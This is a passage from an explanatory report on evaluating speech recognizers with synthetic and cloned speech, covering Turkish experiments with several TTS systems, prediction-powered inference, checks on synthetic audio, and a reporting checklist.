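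Matching the pitch didn't help. Agreement on difficult sentences stayed at 0.38, and the gap grew by about two points. XTTS has 58 built-in voices, and this step only swaps one of them for another whose pitch is closer to the volunteer's. The pitch-matched voices score 0.14 for similarity to the volunteers, barely above the 0.12 for ordinary stock voices, while two recordings of the same volunteer score 0.70.

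The clones score 0.55. They brought the error level closer to the real one, but their gain in sentence agreement, from 0.38 to 0.44, could be due to chance. Clones made from the target recording raised agreement to 0.51, a statistically significant gain. No set came near the pass mark for false alarms. The false alarm rates look similar to the 21 to 34 percent that Lau and colleagues found, although the two studies define a false alarm differently.

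Adding the channel to the stock voice cut the gap from 5.8 to 1.9 points and raised the worth from 9 to 45, but did not improve sentence agreement. Adding it to the clone made the copies harder than the recordings and lowered their worth from 32 to 19. A clone already picks up some of the sound of the recording it imitates, so the processed copies probably got part of the noise and coloring twice.

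The speaking-rate step failed and reveals little about speaking rate. Tuncer and colleagues set XTTS to speak at 0.6 to 1.8 times its normal pace. Coqui's documentation, *XTTS*, warns that speed settings far from 1 can produce artifacts. Coqui's code shows why. The program plans the speech at its usual pace and then stretches or squeezes the result evenly, whereas people who slow down lengthen their vowels and pauses more than their consonants. The team didn't check separately whether the stretched speech was still intelligible, so they don't attribute the 13.5-point gap to timing.

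### Two more synthesizers

The team repeated four of the steps with Chatterbox and VoxCPM2, two newer systems that imitate voices more closely. Their clones score 0.59 and 0.65 for similarity to the volunteer. The next table compares the three systems, using 6 or 19 recognizers.

| Copies | ρ, 6 | ρ, 19 | Size of gap, 19 | τ, 19 | Worth, 6 | Worth, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.38 | 0.40 | 5.3 | 0.80 | 9 | 10 |
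| XTTS, stock voice with channel | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 45 | 43 |
| XTTS, clone | 0.44 | 0.48 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 32 | 60 |
| XTTS, clone with channel | 0.44 | 0.47 | 4.9 | 0.90 | 19 | 22 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.41 | 0.47 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice with channel | 0.35 | 0.41 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 26 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 0.55 | 0.62 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone with channel | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 122 | 70 |
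| VoxCPM2, stock voice | 0.50 | 0.56 | 13.4 | 0.78 | 2 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2, stock voice with channel | 0.51 | 0.55 | 11.5 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 0.62 | 0.65 | 9.3 | 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2, clone with channel | 0.57 | 0.61 | 6.5 | 0.84 | 7 | 8 |
| The real recordings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 251 | 309 |

Cloning the speaker clearly improved agreement between the synthetic and recorded versions on which sentences are hard, from 0.41 to 0.55 with Chatterbox and from 0.50 to 0.62 with VoxCPM2. Neither gain is likely to be chance. Stock voices already give some agreement because the words are the same, and a rare name is hard in any voice. The clone probably adds some of what makes a particular speaker's speech hard to recognize. The channel it inherits from the recording is a less likely explanation, since adding that channel to a stock voice raised agreement by 0.01 at most.

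Tuncer and colleagues conclude that closer clones reproduce more of the recordings' difficulty. The final scores of the three systems fit this conclusion, but part of VoxCPM2's lead existed before cloning. Its stock voice agrees with the recordings about as well as an XTTS clone of the target recording does. Chatterbox gained the most from cloning, although its clones are less close than VoxCPM2's.

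The effect of the channel depends on how difficult the speech already is. Chatterbox's stock voice was already near the right difficulty, and the channel lowered its worth from 56 to 26. Chatterbox's clones were too easy, and the channel raised their worth from 21 to 122, the highest in the study. The evidence for the clones' increase is weak, however, because the channel narrowed the gap by 2.0 points, with an interval from 3.6 points narrower to 0.2 points wider.

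The main comparison also overstates the benefit of cloning. Tuncer and colleagues compare the figure of 122 recordings (70 with 19 recognizers) with about 10 for the stock voice of XTTS, a different synthesizer. With 19 recognizers, Chatterbox's stock voice was equivalent to 66 recordings, so most of the gain from 10 to 70 came from switching synthesizers. For Chatterbox, the main benefit of cloning was better agreement on difficult sentences.

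Ordinary noise can also adjust the error level. Piper, another TTS engine, produced speech that was 8.6 points too easy. Adding background noise or room echo from standard collections raised its worth from 4 to between 31 and 39, but lowered sentence agreement from 0.48 to about 0.40. For XTTS's stock voice, generic noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB raised the worth only from 9 to 15, compared with 45 for the volunteer's own channel. A different noise level might have raised it more.

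### Why the best clones are worth three recordings

VoxCPM2's clones have the best sentence agreement in the study, yet with six recognizers they are worth only three recordings. Their WER is 10.2 points lower than the real recordings' WER. If every sentence became easier by the same amount, the hardest sentences would still be the hardest, so agreement would be perfect even though the error rate was far off. In the invented example above, a gap of 10.2 points makes the synthetic test worth between two and three recordings.

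VoxCPM2's training explains why its speech is so easy to recognize. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers separated the voices in their training audio from other sounds and filtered the clips for quality. They also judge their system by how few errors a recognizer makes on its speech. On one multilingual test, its Turkish had a WER of only 0.82 percent and the highest speaker similarity of the four systems with a Turkish result. Developers of TTS systems want a voice that sounds like the customer and is easy to understand, but a tester needs one that is as hard to understand as the customer's own voice.

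VoxCPM2 still makes mistakes. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish TTS system trained on VoxCPM2's output, reports that 79.2 percent of 681 generated clips passed a human check. The clips that failed didn't necessarily contain wrong words, but the synthesizer probably causes some of the false alarms in Turkish tests.

### The same experiment on VoxForge

Some of the Common Voice results could be specific to that collection. Casanova, Davis and colleagues (2024) report in *XTTS* that most of the system's non-English training data came from Common Voice, so the system may have trained on recordings of some of these volunteers. One of the six recognizers had also trained on Common Voice. As Lebryk and colleagues found with VoxPopuli, a recognizer can respond to the sound of a familiar benchmark, even in cloned speech.

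Tuncer and colleagues therefore repeated the Chatterbox steps with 507 recordings from VoxForge, where volunteers read about ten sentences in a session. The team could tell from the sessions which recordings had the same speaker, so they no longer had to infer it from the voice.

| Copies | Sentence agreement (ρ) | Size of gap, points | τ | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | 0.31 | 4.5 | 0.73 | 8 |
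| Stock voice with channel | 0.35 | 5.5 | 0.73 | 5 |
| Clone | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 52 |
| Clone with channel | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.87 | 54 |
| The real recordings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 156 |

Cloning again improved sentence agreement, by 0.19. The team had taken some of the recordings in order instead of at random, but the gain was nearly the same on the 192 random ones. Cloning also raised the worth from 8 (95 percent interval 3 to 18) to 52 (30 to 76). This is better evidence than any from Common Voice that a clone can improve the error estimate, because the synthesizer is the same and the intervals don't overlap. Adding the channel then hardly changed the worth.

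A test in Chatterbox's stock voice was as informative as 56 real recordings on Common Voice, but only 8 on VoxForge. A synthesizer's usefulness therefore depends on how hard the real recordings are, and a tester needs some of them to find out.

### What still differs

The team made a second set of XTTS clones from the target recordings, changing only the random seed. Sentence agreement between the two synthetic sets was 0.69. Agreement between real recordings and the better XTTS and Chatterbox clones was about three-quarters as high, at 0.51 to 0.55. Some of the disagreement between real and cloned recordings therefore comes from the synthesizer's randomness.

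Averaging the errors over several readings of each sentence should remove much of this randomness. In theory, it could raise the 0.51 for clones of the target recordings to about 0.6. Tuncer and colleagues didn't try this. They also had no second human reading of each sentence, so it is unclear how much a volunteer's own readings would vary.

The overall word error rate (WER) is much steadier than the errors in individual sentences. *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures* (2025) reports that WER changed by only about 0.1 points when a test set was generated several times with the synthesizer Glow-TTS. New errors in some sentences mostly offset those that disappear from others.

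Agreement is also limited because six recognizers give only a rough measure of how hard a sentence is. Even perfect copies would reach an agreement of only about 0.80. Correcting for this limit raises agreement on the XTTS copies to 0.48 for the stock voice, 0.55 for the clone and 0.63 for the clone of the target recording.

The team found almost no relation between the remaining differences and speaking rate, background noise, pauses or the similarity of the clone, and only a weak relation with sentence length. Clear misreadings occurred in only 5 of the 507 sentences. The differences are spread over many sentences, so they may come from small details of how a speaker pronounced a particular word on that occasion. The sentence averages that Minixhofer and colleagues compared did not capture such details either.

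### How far to trust the worth measure

Worth depends only on the total error, so opposite errors can cancel. If half the sentences in a synthetic set are too hard and the other half are too easy, the set can still have exactly the right WER and an enormous worth. The stock voice of XTTS with the channel has the highest worth of the XTTS copies with six recognizers but the lowest sentence agreement, so it would be a poor guide to which sentences a developer should fix.

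A tester could even tune a set to be worth a great many recordings. The Glow-TTS researchers adjusted how much the synthesizer varied its speech until the synthetic WER matched the real one, which would give the set a high worth by construction. They also checked that the proportions of substituted, inserted and deleted words were similar, which can't be determined from a single worth figure.

The estimates are also imprecise. The best set is worth an estimated 122 recordings, with a 95 percent interval of 49 to 239. The interval for the real recordings is 66 to 446. Small errors in the gap change the estimated worth substantially because worth grows quickly as the gap closes. In the invented example, a gap of 1.4 points is worth 131 recordings and a gap of 1.0 is worth 256. Luck probably also contributed to the best set's result, since it was the best of more than a dozen. Tuncer and colleagues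 recommend using a small real sample both to choose the best configuration and to report its worth (an item on their reporting checklist), so the published figure would include the effect of this luck.

A synthetic test's worth in recordings measures only how well it estimates absolute error. With 19 recognizers, Chatterbox's plain clones were worth just 23 recordings, but they ranked the recognizers most accurately, with a τ of 0.95. That means about 4 of the 171 pairs of recognizers were in the wrong order, compared with about 17 for the stock voice of XTTS. Surveys show the same pattern. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) studied an online survey in India with about 25,000 responses a week in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. For estimating the overall vaccination rate, the survey was typically worth a random sample of two people, but such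 surveys were worth more for measuring differences, such as changes over time, because some of the bias cancels.

A tester who has some real recordings can cancel the bias in a similar way, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The recognizer transcribes a large synthetic set and a small number of sentences in both versions. The estimate is then

WER ≈ λ × (average on the large synthetic set) + average of (real − λ × synthetic) on the paired sentences

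where λ is a weight that the tester chooses. With λ = 1, suppose the synthetic WER is 12 percent and the paired recordings are 10 points harder than their copies. The estimate is 22 percent. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap data are biased.

A constant gap then does no harm, and the benefit depends on how well the synthetic errors predict the real ones. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the required sample by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the two. If sentence agreement is a fair stand-in for that correlation, VoxCPM2's clones (0.62) would reduce the number of recordings needed from 100 to about 62, and the Chatterbox clones with the channel (0.50) would reduce it to 75. VoxCPM2's clones would therefore be more useful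 here, although they are worth 3 recordings and the Chatterbox clones are worth 122.

These savings are optimistic. Sentence agreement is a rank correlation of errors averaged over six recognizers, and the correlation for a single recognizer is probably lower. The extra synthetic sentences must resemble the paired ones in speakers and wording, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) advises having many more of them than real recordings. With very few recordings, the method can do worse than using the recordings alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for ten recordings. Tuncer and colleagues describe worth as an effective sample size in the sense of prediction-powered inference, but their definition assumes that the synthetic set is used without that method's correction.

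All the speech in the study is Turkish, and volunteers read it from a screen. A synthetic set could be much less useful for conversation, because a clone reading a transcript would miss most of the hesitations and swallowed words. Cloning also requires suitable recordings and the right to use them. The rules of the current Turkish release, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), forbid attempts to determine who the speakers are. Matching voices without naming anyone may be allowed, but testers should check before they clone volunteers' voices.

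## How to design and report a speech test when some or all of the speech is synthetic

The Turkish experiments showed that a synthetic test can rank recognizers well but still give inaccurate error rates. Testers should therefore decide what the test is for before choosing the speech.

### Matching the speech to the purpose

A developer can often use synthetic speech to cut a list of twenty recognizers to five. The best Turkish clones put only about 4 of 171 pairs of recognizers in the wrong order. But in Meta's comparison of 22 languages, a synthetic voice changed which recognizer came first in seven. Tuncer and colleagues recommend synthetic speech for coarse comparisons but not for separating close competitors, so choosing among the last five requires recordings.

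Even a coarse ranking of models can be wrong if one of them was trained on speech from the synthesizer used in the test. Goodarzi and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on synthetic versions of children's stories, then tested it on another collection, in which children talk with a science tutor. Fine-tuning lowered the word error rate (WER) from 8.2 to 4.8 percent on synthetic versions of these conversations, but only from 22.2 to 21.0 percent on the recordings. When Whisper was fine-tuned on recorded conversations instead, its WER was almost the same on the synthetic versions, at 4.4 percent, but much lower on the recordings, at 14.6 percent.

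An absolute error rate has to be measured on recordings of the people and situations it is meant to describe. Tuncer and colleagues point out that a synthetic set only as informative as ten recordings does not justify reporting WER to one decimal place.

Synthetic speech works best as a first pass for finding failures. A tester can synthesize 10,000 sentences, collect the ones the recognizer gets wrong, and have people record those to rule out errors that occur only with synthetic speech. The tester should also have people record a random sample of the sentences that passed, because some will fail when a person says them.

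Synthetic speech is most useful when the tester wants to change one thing and keep everything else the same. In *S3-Bench*, a test of spoken science questions, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared questions containing an abbreviation with versions that gave the full term. They concluded that spoken abbreviations limit what models can answer. Eight of the ten systems did better with the full term, but the average gain was only 0.7 percentage points. If a person had recorded both versions, small differences in the reading could easily have hidden a gain of that size or produced a false one.

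### What a small set of recordings adds

Prediction-powered inference, introduced with the Turkish results, needs n sentences in both recorded and synthetic form and a much larger number, N, in synthetic form only. Rearranged, its formula is

estimate = ȳ + λ(X̄ − x̄)

Here ȳ is the average error rate on the n recordings, x̄ is the average on their synthetic copies, and X̄ is the average on the N other synthetic sentences. The weight λ sets how much the synthetic results count, and with λ = 0 the tester ignores them.

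Suppose a recognizer gets 20 percent of words wrong on 100 recordings, 14 percent on synthetic copies of them, and 12 percent on 10,000 other synthetic sentences. The higher error rate on the copies than on the other synthetic sentences suggests that the 100 recorded sentences happened to be harder than average. The true error rate on recorded speech is therefore probably a little below 20 percent.

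Suppose also that the standard deviation of error rates across sentences is 20 points for both kinds of speech, and that the correlation ρ between a sentence's recorded and synthetic error rates is 0.55. These invented figures give the following results.

| Method | Estimate, % | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech only | 12.0 | 11.6–12.4 |
| Recordings only | 20.0 | 16.1–23.9 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 18.0 | 14.3–21.7 |
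| Both, best λ (0.54) | 18.9 | 15.6–22.2 |

The synthetic estimate has by far the narrowest interval, but it is the only one that is badly wrong. Adding more synthetic sentences would narrow the interval further without correcting the error.

The best weight depends on the correlation. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(σ_y² − 2λρσ_xσ_y + λ²σ_x²) / n

where σ_y and σ_x are the standard deviations for recorded and synthetic speech. This is smallest when λ = ρσ_y/σ_x, and it then equals σ_y²(1 − ρ²)/n. An estimate from m recordings alone has a variance of σ_y²/m. Setting the two equal gives

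m = n / (1 − ρ²)

With the synthetic set, n recordings are therefore as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) recordings without it.

| Correlation ρ | 100 recordings count as about |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 117 |
| 0.55 | 143 |
| 0.71 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

The first two values match the sentence agreement of the XTTS stock voice and the Chatterbox clones in the Turkish study. They are only an illustration, because sentence agreement is a rank correlation and the formula uses the ordinary correlation between item scores. A tester can calculate the ordinary correlation from the pairs.

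A poor choice of λ can make the estimate less precise than using the recordings alone. With equal standard deviations, λ = 1 helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.38, λ = 1 would widen the margin of error in the example from 3.9 to 4.4 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates λ from the data and shows that, with enough data, the result is essentially never worse than using the recordings alone.

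The method has two conditions that a speech test can easily break. *Prediction-Powered Inference* assumes in its basic form that both sets of items come from the same population, so the tester should randomly choose which sentences to record. The recordings must also represent the speech of interest, because the method estimates the error rate only for the kind of speech recorded. If employees read scripts in a quiet office, adding synthetic sentences will not make the result an error rate for customers on the phone.

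The simple formulas also treat each sentence as independent. A hundred sentences from one person share that person's accent and microphone, so they provide much less information about other speakers than one sentence from each of a hundred people.

To compare two recognizers, the tester applies the same method to the difference between their error rates on each sentence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* explains that the correlation between these differences in synthetic and recorded speech can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either recognizer alone. For example, both recognizers may get a long foreign name wrong in both kinds of speech. This raises each recognizer's correlation but doesn't help the tester decide which one is better.

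*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses the squared correlation of the differences to choose between automatic scores for machine translation. A speech tester could choose a synthesizer the same way, by synthesizing the recorded sentences with each candidate and keeping the one with the highest squared correlation.

### Checking the synthetic audio

Most test builders check their synthetic audio before using it, but the usual checks do not measure whether models respond to it as they do to human speech. S3-Bench has one of the more careful procedures. Its 1,980 questions contain terms such as BRCA, a gene name that scientists pronounce "bracka". The team looked up doubtful pronunciations in videos and reference works, synthesized the questions, and had speech recognizers transcribe them. When a transcript did not match the question, someone inspected the clip and synthesized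 it again if necessary.

Four annotators then judged 400 of the clips, 100 each, and found 98 to 100 percent phonetically accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the questions reliably simulate realistic scientific inquiries. The check supports only the narrower claim that a listener would hear the intended words, which guards against marking a model wrong because the synthesizer garbled a term. But the annotators were looking for "pristine clarity", and a student asking about a gene for the first time may hesitate over the name or get it wrong. The team had also chosen voice samples with high automatic quality scores, which removes some of the bad microphones and noisy rooms that real users have.

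Test builders often discard any clip that a recognizer gets wrong, which removes difficult words along with faulty audio. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by running recognizers on human recordings and synthetic versions of the same sentences. The paper is about grading TTS systems, but filtering test clips involves the same kind of decision.

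On audiobook recordings, the recognizer OWSM missed 1.5 percent of common words and 32.9 percent of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On the FLEURS recordings, it missed 3.2 percent of common words and 66.7 percent of very rare ones, though that set had only 60 very rare words. A filter that relied on OWSM would often reject a sentence with a rare name even if a person had read it perfectly.

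Synthesizing the sentence again does not solve this. Borodin and colleagues made eight versions of each audiobook sentence with the synthesizer F5-TTS. OWSM missed 21.8 percent of the very rare words in all eight versions, and 0.2 percent of the common words. A test builder who dropped a sentence after eight failed attempts would lose many of the sentences that a test of names or technical terms most needs.

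OWSM's own errors caused many of these rejections. The team took the very rare words that at least one of three recognizers had transcribed correctly from the human recording. OWSM missed 10.1 percent of them in every synthetic version, but only 3.4 percent were missed by all three recognizers in every version. Part of this drop is automatic, because a word has more chances to pass with three recognizers. In the synthetic speech, for example, OWSM transcribed "stile" as "style", while the other two got it right. All three got "Phoebe" wrong in every synthetic version, with transcripts such as "fuby", so the synthesizer had probably mispronounced it.

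Borodin and colleagues found that ignoring the words a recognizer also misses in human speech hides real synthesis errors. On words that OWSM missed in the audiobook recordings, the other two recognizers found synthesis errors 4 to 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent on words OWSM had recognized. The other two also rejected about half of the errors that remained after the missed words were excluded.

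A better use of a recognizer is to choose which clips people should listen to. If a listener confirms the pronunciation, the clip should stay in the test even if every recognizer fails on it. S3-Bench partly follows this approach, but its final set is still about a tenth smaller than the roughly 2,200 texts it started with. The discarded questions may have been harder than the rest, since specialized pronunciations caused many of the problems. A list of the discarded questions would let readers check whether they were harder.

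The choice of recognizer can also favor particular models. S3-Bench used versions of Qwen3-ASR to find suspicious clips, and it tests speech-language models from the same developer, among others. If those models share the recognizer's strengths, the remaining clips may suit them a little better than they suit competing models.

Automatic quality scores are no substitute for these checks. *LuxSQA* (Hosseini-Kivanani, Matassoni and Brutti, 2026) used five kinds of synthetic speech to train models that answer spoken questions in Luxembourgish. OmniVoice clones had the highest overall quality score, yet the models trained on them did worse than models trained on several of the other kinds. The overall scores ranged only from 3.19 to 3.38 out of 5, so they could hardly distinguish the five kinds. This result concerns training, but test builders have no more reason to trust such scores.

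### Varying the voices and the noise

A test with one synthetic voice measures performance on that voice. In *Preservation of Language Understanding Capabilities in Speech-Aware Large Language Models*, Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2025) examined whether models give different speakers different answers. From about 154,000 written tasks, they selected 2,470 that someone could plausibly say aloud. They used voice cloning to produce each one in 29 accents and in 14 combinations of age and gender, because recording every speaker on every task was not feasible.

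The test covered four models. In more than 98 percent of the tasks that a model solved for at least one voice, it gave a wrong answer for at least one other. This doesn't necessarily show severe unfairness, because answering all 43 voices correctly is a very strict standard. A model with a 90 percent chance of success for each voice, regardless of accent or age, would meet it only about 1 percent of the time.

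A fairness score based only on consistency can also be high for an inaccurate model. Kubis and colleagues count a task as fair if every speaker gets the same result, right or wrong. By this measure, Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest overall fairness score, 83 percent, although it answered only 8 percent of the spoken tasks correctly. To detect whether a model disadvantages a group, a tester should compare average accuracy between groups and run each voice more than once to measure random variation. The tester should then confirm any large gap with recordings, since a cloned accent may differ from a real one.

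A test of the effects of noise needs both recorded and synthetic speech. Several earlier noise benchmarks used recorded speech for some tasks and synthetic speech for others. To isolate the effect of the speech source, a tester can use four versions of the same sentences. The figures in this invented example are word error rates.

| | Clean | Noisy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
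| Synthetic | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

Noise adds twice as many errors to the recordings as to the synthetic speech, but it multiplies the error rate by 1.75 in both rows. The synthetic test therefore understates the effect of noise when measured by added errors, but not when measured by the ratio, so the tester should choose a measure before seeing the results. The difference between the two increases is also harder to measure than either increase alone. If errors in the four versions were unrelated, measuring the difference as precisely as a single increase would take about twice as many sentences.

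The Turkish study used a similar design to test voice and channel. Adding the volunteer's channel raised the WER of the XTTS stock voice by 3.9 points and that of the clone by 4.7, so the channel had nearly the same effect on both. Tuncer and colleagues describe the effects of voice and channel as not additive, but that is true only of the size of the gap from real speech. A tester should therefore look at the error rates themselves before concluding that two factors interact.

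### Fresh and private recordings

A test's reference recordings should not come from a well-known benchmark, because models may respond to its characteristic sound. A tester can record new speech or keep a set of recordings private. For the Open ASR Leaderboard, Hugging Face obtained about 30 hours of private English recordings from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. The recordings cover American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents, and about two-thirds of the audio is conversation.

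Hugging Face runs the models itself and publishes averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. It withholds the scores for individual datasets so that developers cannot target one supplier or accent.

Some developers may have an advantage even on a private test set, because the two companies also sell speech data for training, and a developer who bought similar recordings could do better on the set without having seen it. Hugging Face asked the companies not to sell the test recordings, and it leaves the private results out of the main average by default. Keeping the set private also prevents outsiders from finding errors in its transcripts, as they did with VoxPopuli, whose data were public.

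A tester can also cheaply refresh a synthetic test with new sentences and voices. This prevents models from memorizing the answers, but a model trained on the same synthesizer keeps its advantage, as the children's speech results show.

### When recording is worth the cost

Once a tester has begun recording, synthetic speech saves less recording than it seems to. At a correlation of 0.55, adding a large synthetic set to 100 recordings is equivalent to making 43 more, or about seven minutes of speech at ten seconds per sentence. If ordinary adults can read the sentences, recording more people is simpler and involves no hidden assumptions.

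Avoiding a recording is more useful when speakers are hard to reach, such as young children, patients or speakers of a rare dialect. But a synthesizer may also imitate these speakers poorly, which lowers the correlation between results on synthetic and recorded speech and so reduces the number of recordings that can be avoided. Testers have to measure this correlation on pairs of recorded and synthetic speech from these speakers rather than assume it from results on adults.

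Synthetic speech also reduces some privacy risks. A bank can test how well a voice agent recognizes account numbers with invented customers instead of stored calls. Cloning adds a different risk, because a copy of someone's voice can say things the person never agreed to say. Consent to record a voice should not count as consent to clone it. Tuncer and colleagues worked from public collections and share their clones only on request.

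In languages with few speakers, synthetic speech may be the only way to produce enough audio for training. LuxSQA used about 48,000 synthetic questions from each source for training, and about 230,000 in its largest mixture, then tested the models on 300 questions recorded by two native speakers. The best models built on the language model EuroLLM scored 60 to 62 percent after synthetic training, according to two AI judges, compared with 33 percent after only general training in Luxembourgish. But a model built on Apertus scored 62.5 percent with only the general training.

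Hosseini-Kivanani and colleagues directly measured how their models handled human speech, although two speakers cannot represent a whole country. Their approach of using synthetic speech for the large training set and recordings for the small test set would also suit other small languages. A tester who cannot get even a few recordings can still publish synthetic results, but should describe them as results on synthetic speech, not as estimates of performance on human speech.

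### What to report

Tuncer and colleagues propose a checklist for recognizer results on synthetic speech. The first six rows of the table follow this checklist, and the last four cover problems from other studies.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| TTS system, voices and any cloning | Different synthesizers can give very different error rates |
| A small set of recordings from the intended use | Without it, nobody can measure the gap |
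| Agreement on the ranking, with an interval | A few recognizers can agree by luck |
| Difference in WER for each recognizer | An average can hide a voice that favors one system |
| Agreement on difficult sentences, and the false-alarm rate | A correct average can come from the wrong errors |
| Worth in real recordings | It shows how precisely the set can estimate an error rate |
| The exact text given to the synthesizer | Cleaned transcripts lose hesitations and self-corrections |
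| Rules for discarding clips, and the number discarded | Filtering can remove rare words |
| Noise type, signal-to-noise ratio and channel | "Noisy speech" covers very different conditions |
| Number of syntheses and model runs | Both the synthesizer and the model can vary by chance |

Tuncer and colleagues also suggest adding the real channel only if the synthetic speech is still too easy. If a tester chooses a version and reports its results on the same recordings, those results may look good partly by luck. To avoid this, the tester can use half of the speakers to choose the version and the other half to report results.

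For the invented recognizer above, a useful report would give an estimated error rate of 18.9 percent, with an interval from 15.6 to 22.2. It would also say that the estimate uses 100 recordings and 10,000 synthetic sentences, and that the error rate was 6 points lower on the synthetic copies than on the recordings. Readers couldn't work any of this out from the synthetic result of 12.0 percent alone.
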